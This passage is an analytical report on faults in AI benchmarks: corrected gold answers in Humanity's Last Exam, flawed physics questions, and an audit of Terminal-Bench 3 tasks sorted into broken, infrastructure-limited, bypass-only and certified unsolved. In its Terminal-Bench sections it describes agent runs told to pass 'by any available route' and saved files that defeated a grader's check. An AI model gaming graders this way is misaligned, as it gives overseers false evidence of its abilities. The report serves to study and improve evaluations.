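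If scores on all the other questions stayed the same, dividing the gain on the whole set by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed. For GPT-5.2 the share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and it is nearly the same for most of the other models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the gold answer that the reviewers thought worth correcting.

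### How far to trust the corrections

After the repair, most models scored higher on the changed questions than on the rest. Grok scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones, as inferred from its other scores. The figures for GPT-5.2 are 52% and 40%, and those for Gemini 3 Pro are nearly equal.

One would expect this if the screening had let in easy questions with wrong gold answers. The unchanged questions also include uncertain ones, some of which must still have faults that lower the models' scores. But the review process may also have raised scores on the repaired questions, because the reviewers saw the models' answers and models suggested some of the repairs. That could have made the experts more willing to adopt answers that models often gave. Zhai and colleagues say that they treated the models' answers as a signal and left the decisions to experts. They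 don't report a comparison with experts who never saw those answers, which would distinguish the two explanations.

Some corrections are hard to dispute. One question asked where the damage was in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles. The gold answer was the wrong part of the brainstem, and the reviewers changed it to the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

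Others depend on how one reads the question. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what share of the draft the larger model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly all, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

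In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the physicists Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the physics questions while selecting hard ones for a study of how well models check each other's reasoning. They kept the 99 text-only questions that had an exact answer and took several steps of physical reasoning. On close review, the gold answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. With so few questions, the true error rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

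They also dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main study because those contradicted themselves, described an imaginary physics too loosely, or had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The gold answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it loses the point even if its reasoning is correct.

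### HLE scores in late 2026

Faults like these matter more as scores go up. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on HLE's 2,158 text-only questions, 55.5%, in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Suppose a perfect solver gets every unchanged question right and a fifth of the changed ones, about the share Claude Opus 4.6 got right before the repair. It would score roughly 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.20, or 79%, on the original HLE. On that assumption, Fable 5.2 is about five points below a perfect solver, and about 21 of the 26 points it lost were on faulty questions.

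The estimate is rough because it applies a share from the text-only questions to the whole exam. A stronger model may also guess the intended meaning of a badly worded question, which would raise the ceiling, while faults among the uncertain questions would lower it. Still, the original HLE is no longer of much use for measuring how the best models differ in ability.

HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the company's current index, which no longer includes the original HLE. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the company's tests in October 2026. Comparing that score with Fable 5.2's 74.2% doesn't show what the refinement changed, because the models and questions both differ and only Fable's score is known to have involved tools. Running one model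 on both sets under the same conditions would show the effect of the refinement.

Models taking HLE also state how confident they are in each answer. After Zhai and colleagues repaired the questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by about 2 to 11 points. They suggest that confidence could help flag unclear questions. A wrong gold answer to a clearly worded question would not lower a model's confidence, because the model never sees the gold answer. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repair. This suggests that the model had often been sure of answers that were marked wrong under the old gold answers.

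### Running the author's own solution

An agent task has more parts that can fail than a question does. A task in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer work, comes with an instruction, files, a software environment, the author's solution and a grading program. A fault in any of them can give every agent a zero.

In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited the development records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs costing $105,933. Of these runs, 21,219 were ordinary agent attempts. In another 4,668, the agent was told to pass by any available route, to find out what the grader could be made to accept. The rest were 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 runs of empty solutions.

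A reference-solution run tests the task author's solution in the same environment and with the same grader as an agent's work. If the grader rejects that solution, the fault may lie in the solution, the environment or the grader, and an agent's score of zero is meaningless until someone fixes the fault. If the grader accepts an empty solution, agents can earn points without doing any work, as in the airline tasks that do-nothing agents pass. When every agent fails a task, the reference run is more useful than the empty-solution test.

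### Sorting the 125 unsolved tasks

Of the 639 tasks, 125 had no honest pass from any agent. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of these through checks in a fixed order and gave it the first label that fit.

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks | What the benchmark's makers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the author's solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 | Repair the solution, grader or task files |
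| Did infrastructure cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Limited by infrastructure | 8 | Make the environment work before drawing conclusions |
| Is there firm evidence that a run can pass by bypassing the grader? | Passable only by a bypass | 4 | Redesign or exclude the task |
| Is there at least one reference run, and did all of them pass? | Certified unsolved | 78 | Keep the task as a candidate for a hard one |
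| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 | Leave the question open until there is more evidence |

Two tasks with a 0% pass rate show why the distinction matters. In the first, agents failed all 33 attempts, but the author's solution passed and the infrastructure mostly worked. The agents worked at length, producing a median of 275,373 output tokens per failed attempt. In the second, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done anything of substance.

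The researchers counted a bypass only when they found, without relying on the score, a saved file that defeated the intended check at the moment of grading. A suspicious gap in scores was not enough, nor was a change that the agent later undid.

Each task gets only the first label that fits, so the smaller counts may be too low. A task with both a broken reference solution and a weak grader counts only as broken, so more than four of the 125 tasks may have been open to a bypass.

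Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) have definite faults. If the 21 uncertified tasks were also broken, the share would be 38%. Judging by the published counts, none of the uncertified tasks has a passing reference run on record, so nobody has yet shown that the grader will accept an honest solution to any of them.

The labels involve some judgment. A panel of language models helped classify 53 disputed runs, and its labels matched human labels on 41 of them. Moving the infrastructure rule's threshold slightly above or below one half changes the label of only one to three tasks.

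### Low pass rates among rejected tasks

The same records include 555 proposals that the benchmark's makers rejected. A language model used the review discussions to label each one with a main reason for rejection, so pass rates can be compared across kinds of fault.

| Main reason for rejection | Average honest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Quality or metadata problems | 45% |
| Grader open to a bypass | 41% |
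| Broken, or results vary between runs | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | 17% |
| Grader too closely tied to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

A pass rate near 64% suggests that a task is too easy. A rate near 17% could come from a hard task, a vague instruction or an unreliable environment, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. Benchmark makers who accept every task that agents fail will collect all three. Tasks with a weak grader fall in the middle of the range, so checking only unsolved tasks would miss many of them.

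### What a passing reference run leaves open

The 78 certified tasks are better evidence of difficulty than the original 125, but certification shows only that the grader accepted the author's solution, that infrastructure caused fewer than half of the failures, that nobody found a bypass, and that every agent failed. It doesn't show that the agents failed at what the task was meant to test.

Only 25 of the 78 tasks had two or more reference runs. The other 53 had one, which could have passed by luck if results vary from run to run. Repeating the run would guard against this, though luck alone is unlikely to explain a zero. If a faulty environment rejected correct work 80% of the time, the chance of it rejecting 18 correct attempts in a row would be 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%, and a single reference run would probably have failed too.

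A more serious problem is a fault that the author's reference solution doesn't trigger. Suppose a task asks for a list of customers sorted by how much they spent, and the grader compares the agent's file with the author's, character by character. The author happened to list two customers who spent the same amount in alphabetical order. An agent that lists them the other way has followed the instruction but fails every time. The reference solution would still pass every run, and the grader would correctly reject an empty submission.

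The author may also know something that the instruction leaves out, such as which of two date formats the grader accepts. The author's own solution will use that knowledge without anyone noticing. The remedy is a second solution by someone who has seen only what the agent sees. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend independent solutions for this reason, and point out that even the 25 tasks with repeated runs lack such evidence.

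Finally, an agent can fail a sound task before it reaches the difficult part. If a task is meant to test whether an agent can find a subtle error in a program, but the agent runs out of time installing the software, it scores zero because of the installation. This is clear only from the record of what the agent did. The researchers examined these records in a separate review, and left a case unresolved when the record didn't show where the attempt had gone wrong.

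The amount of work a successful run takes is another clue to a task's difficulty, though only for tasks that some agent has passed. For each of 346 such tasks, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at the honest pass that used the fewest output tokens. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for the 129 they passed more often. The groups overlap, though. A randomly chosen task from the rarely passed group took more tokens than one from the other group 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Token counts also depend on how wordy a model is and which tools it has.

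For tasks that no agent has passed, the researchers propose an experiment with hints, which they have not yet run. The tester keeps the task, model and budget the same and gives the agent a little more information in each round. If agents start to pass once they are told which date format to use, the instructions were missing a fact. If they still fail after a hint that explains half of the method, the task is probably hard for the reason its author intended.
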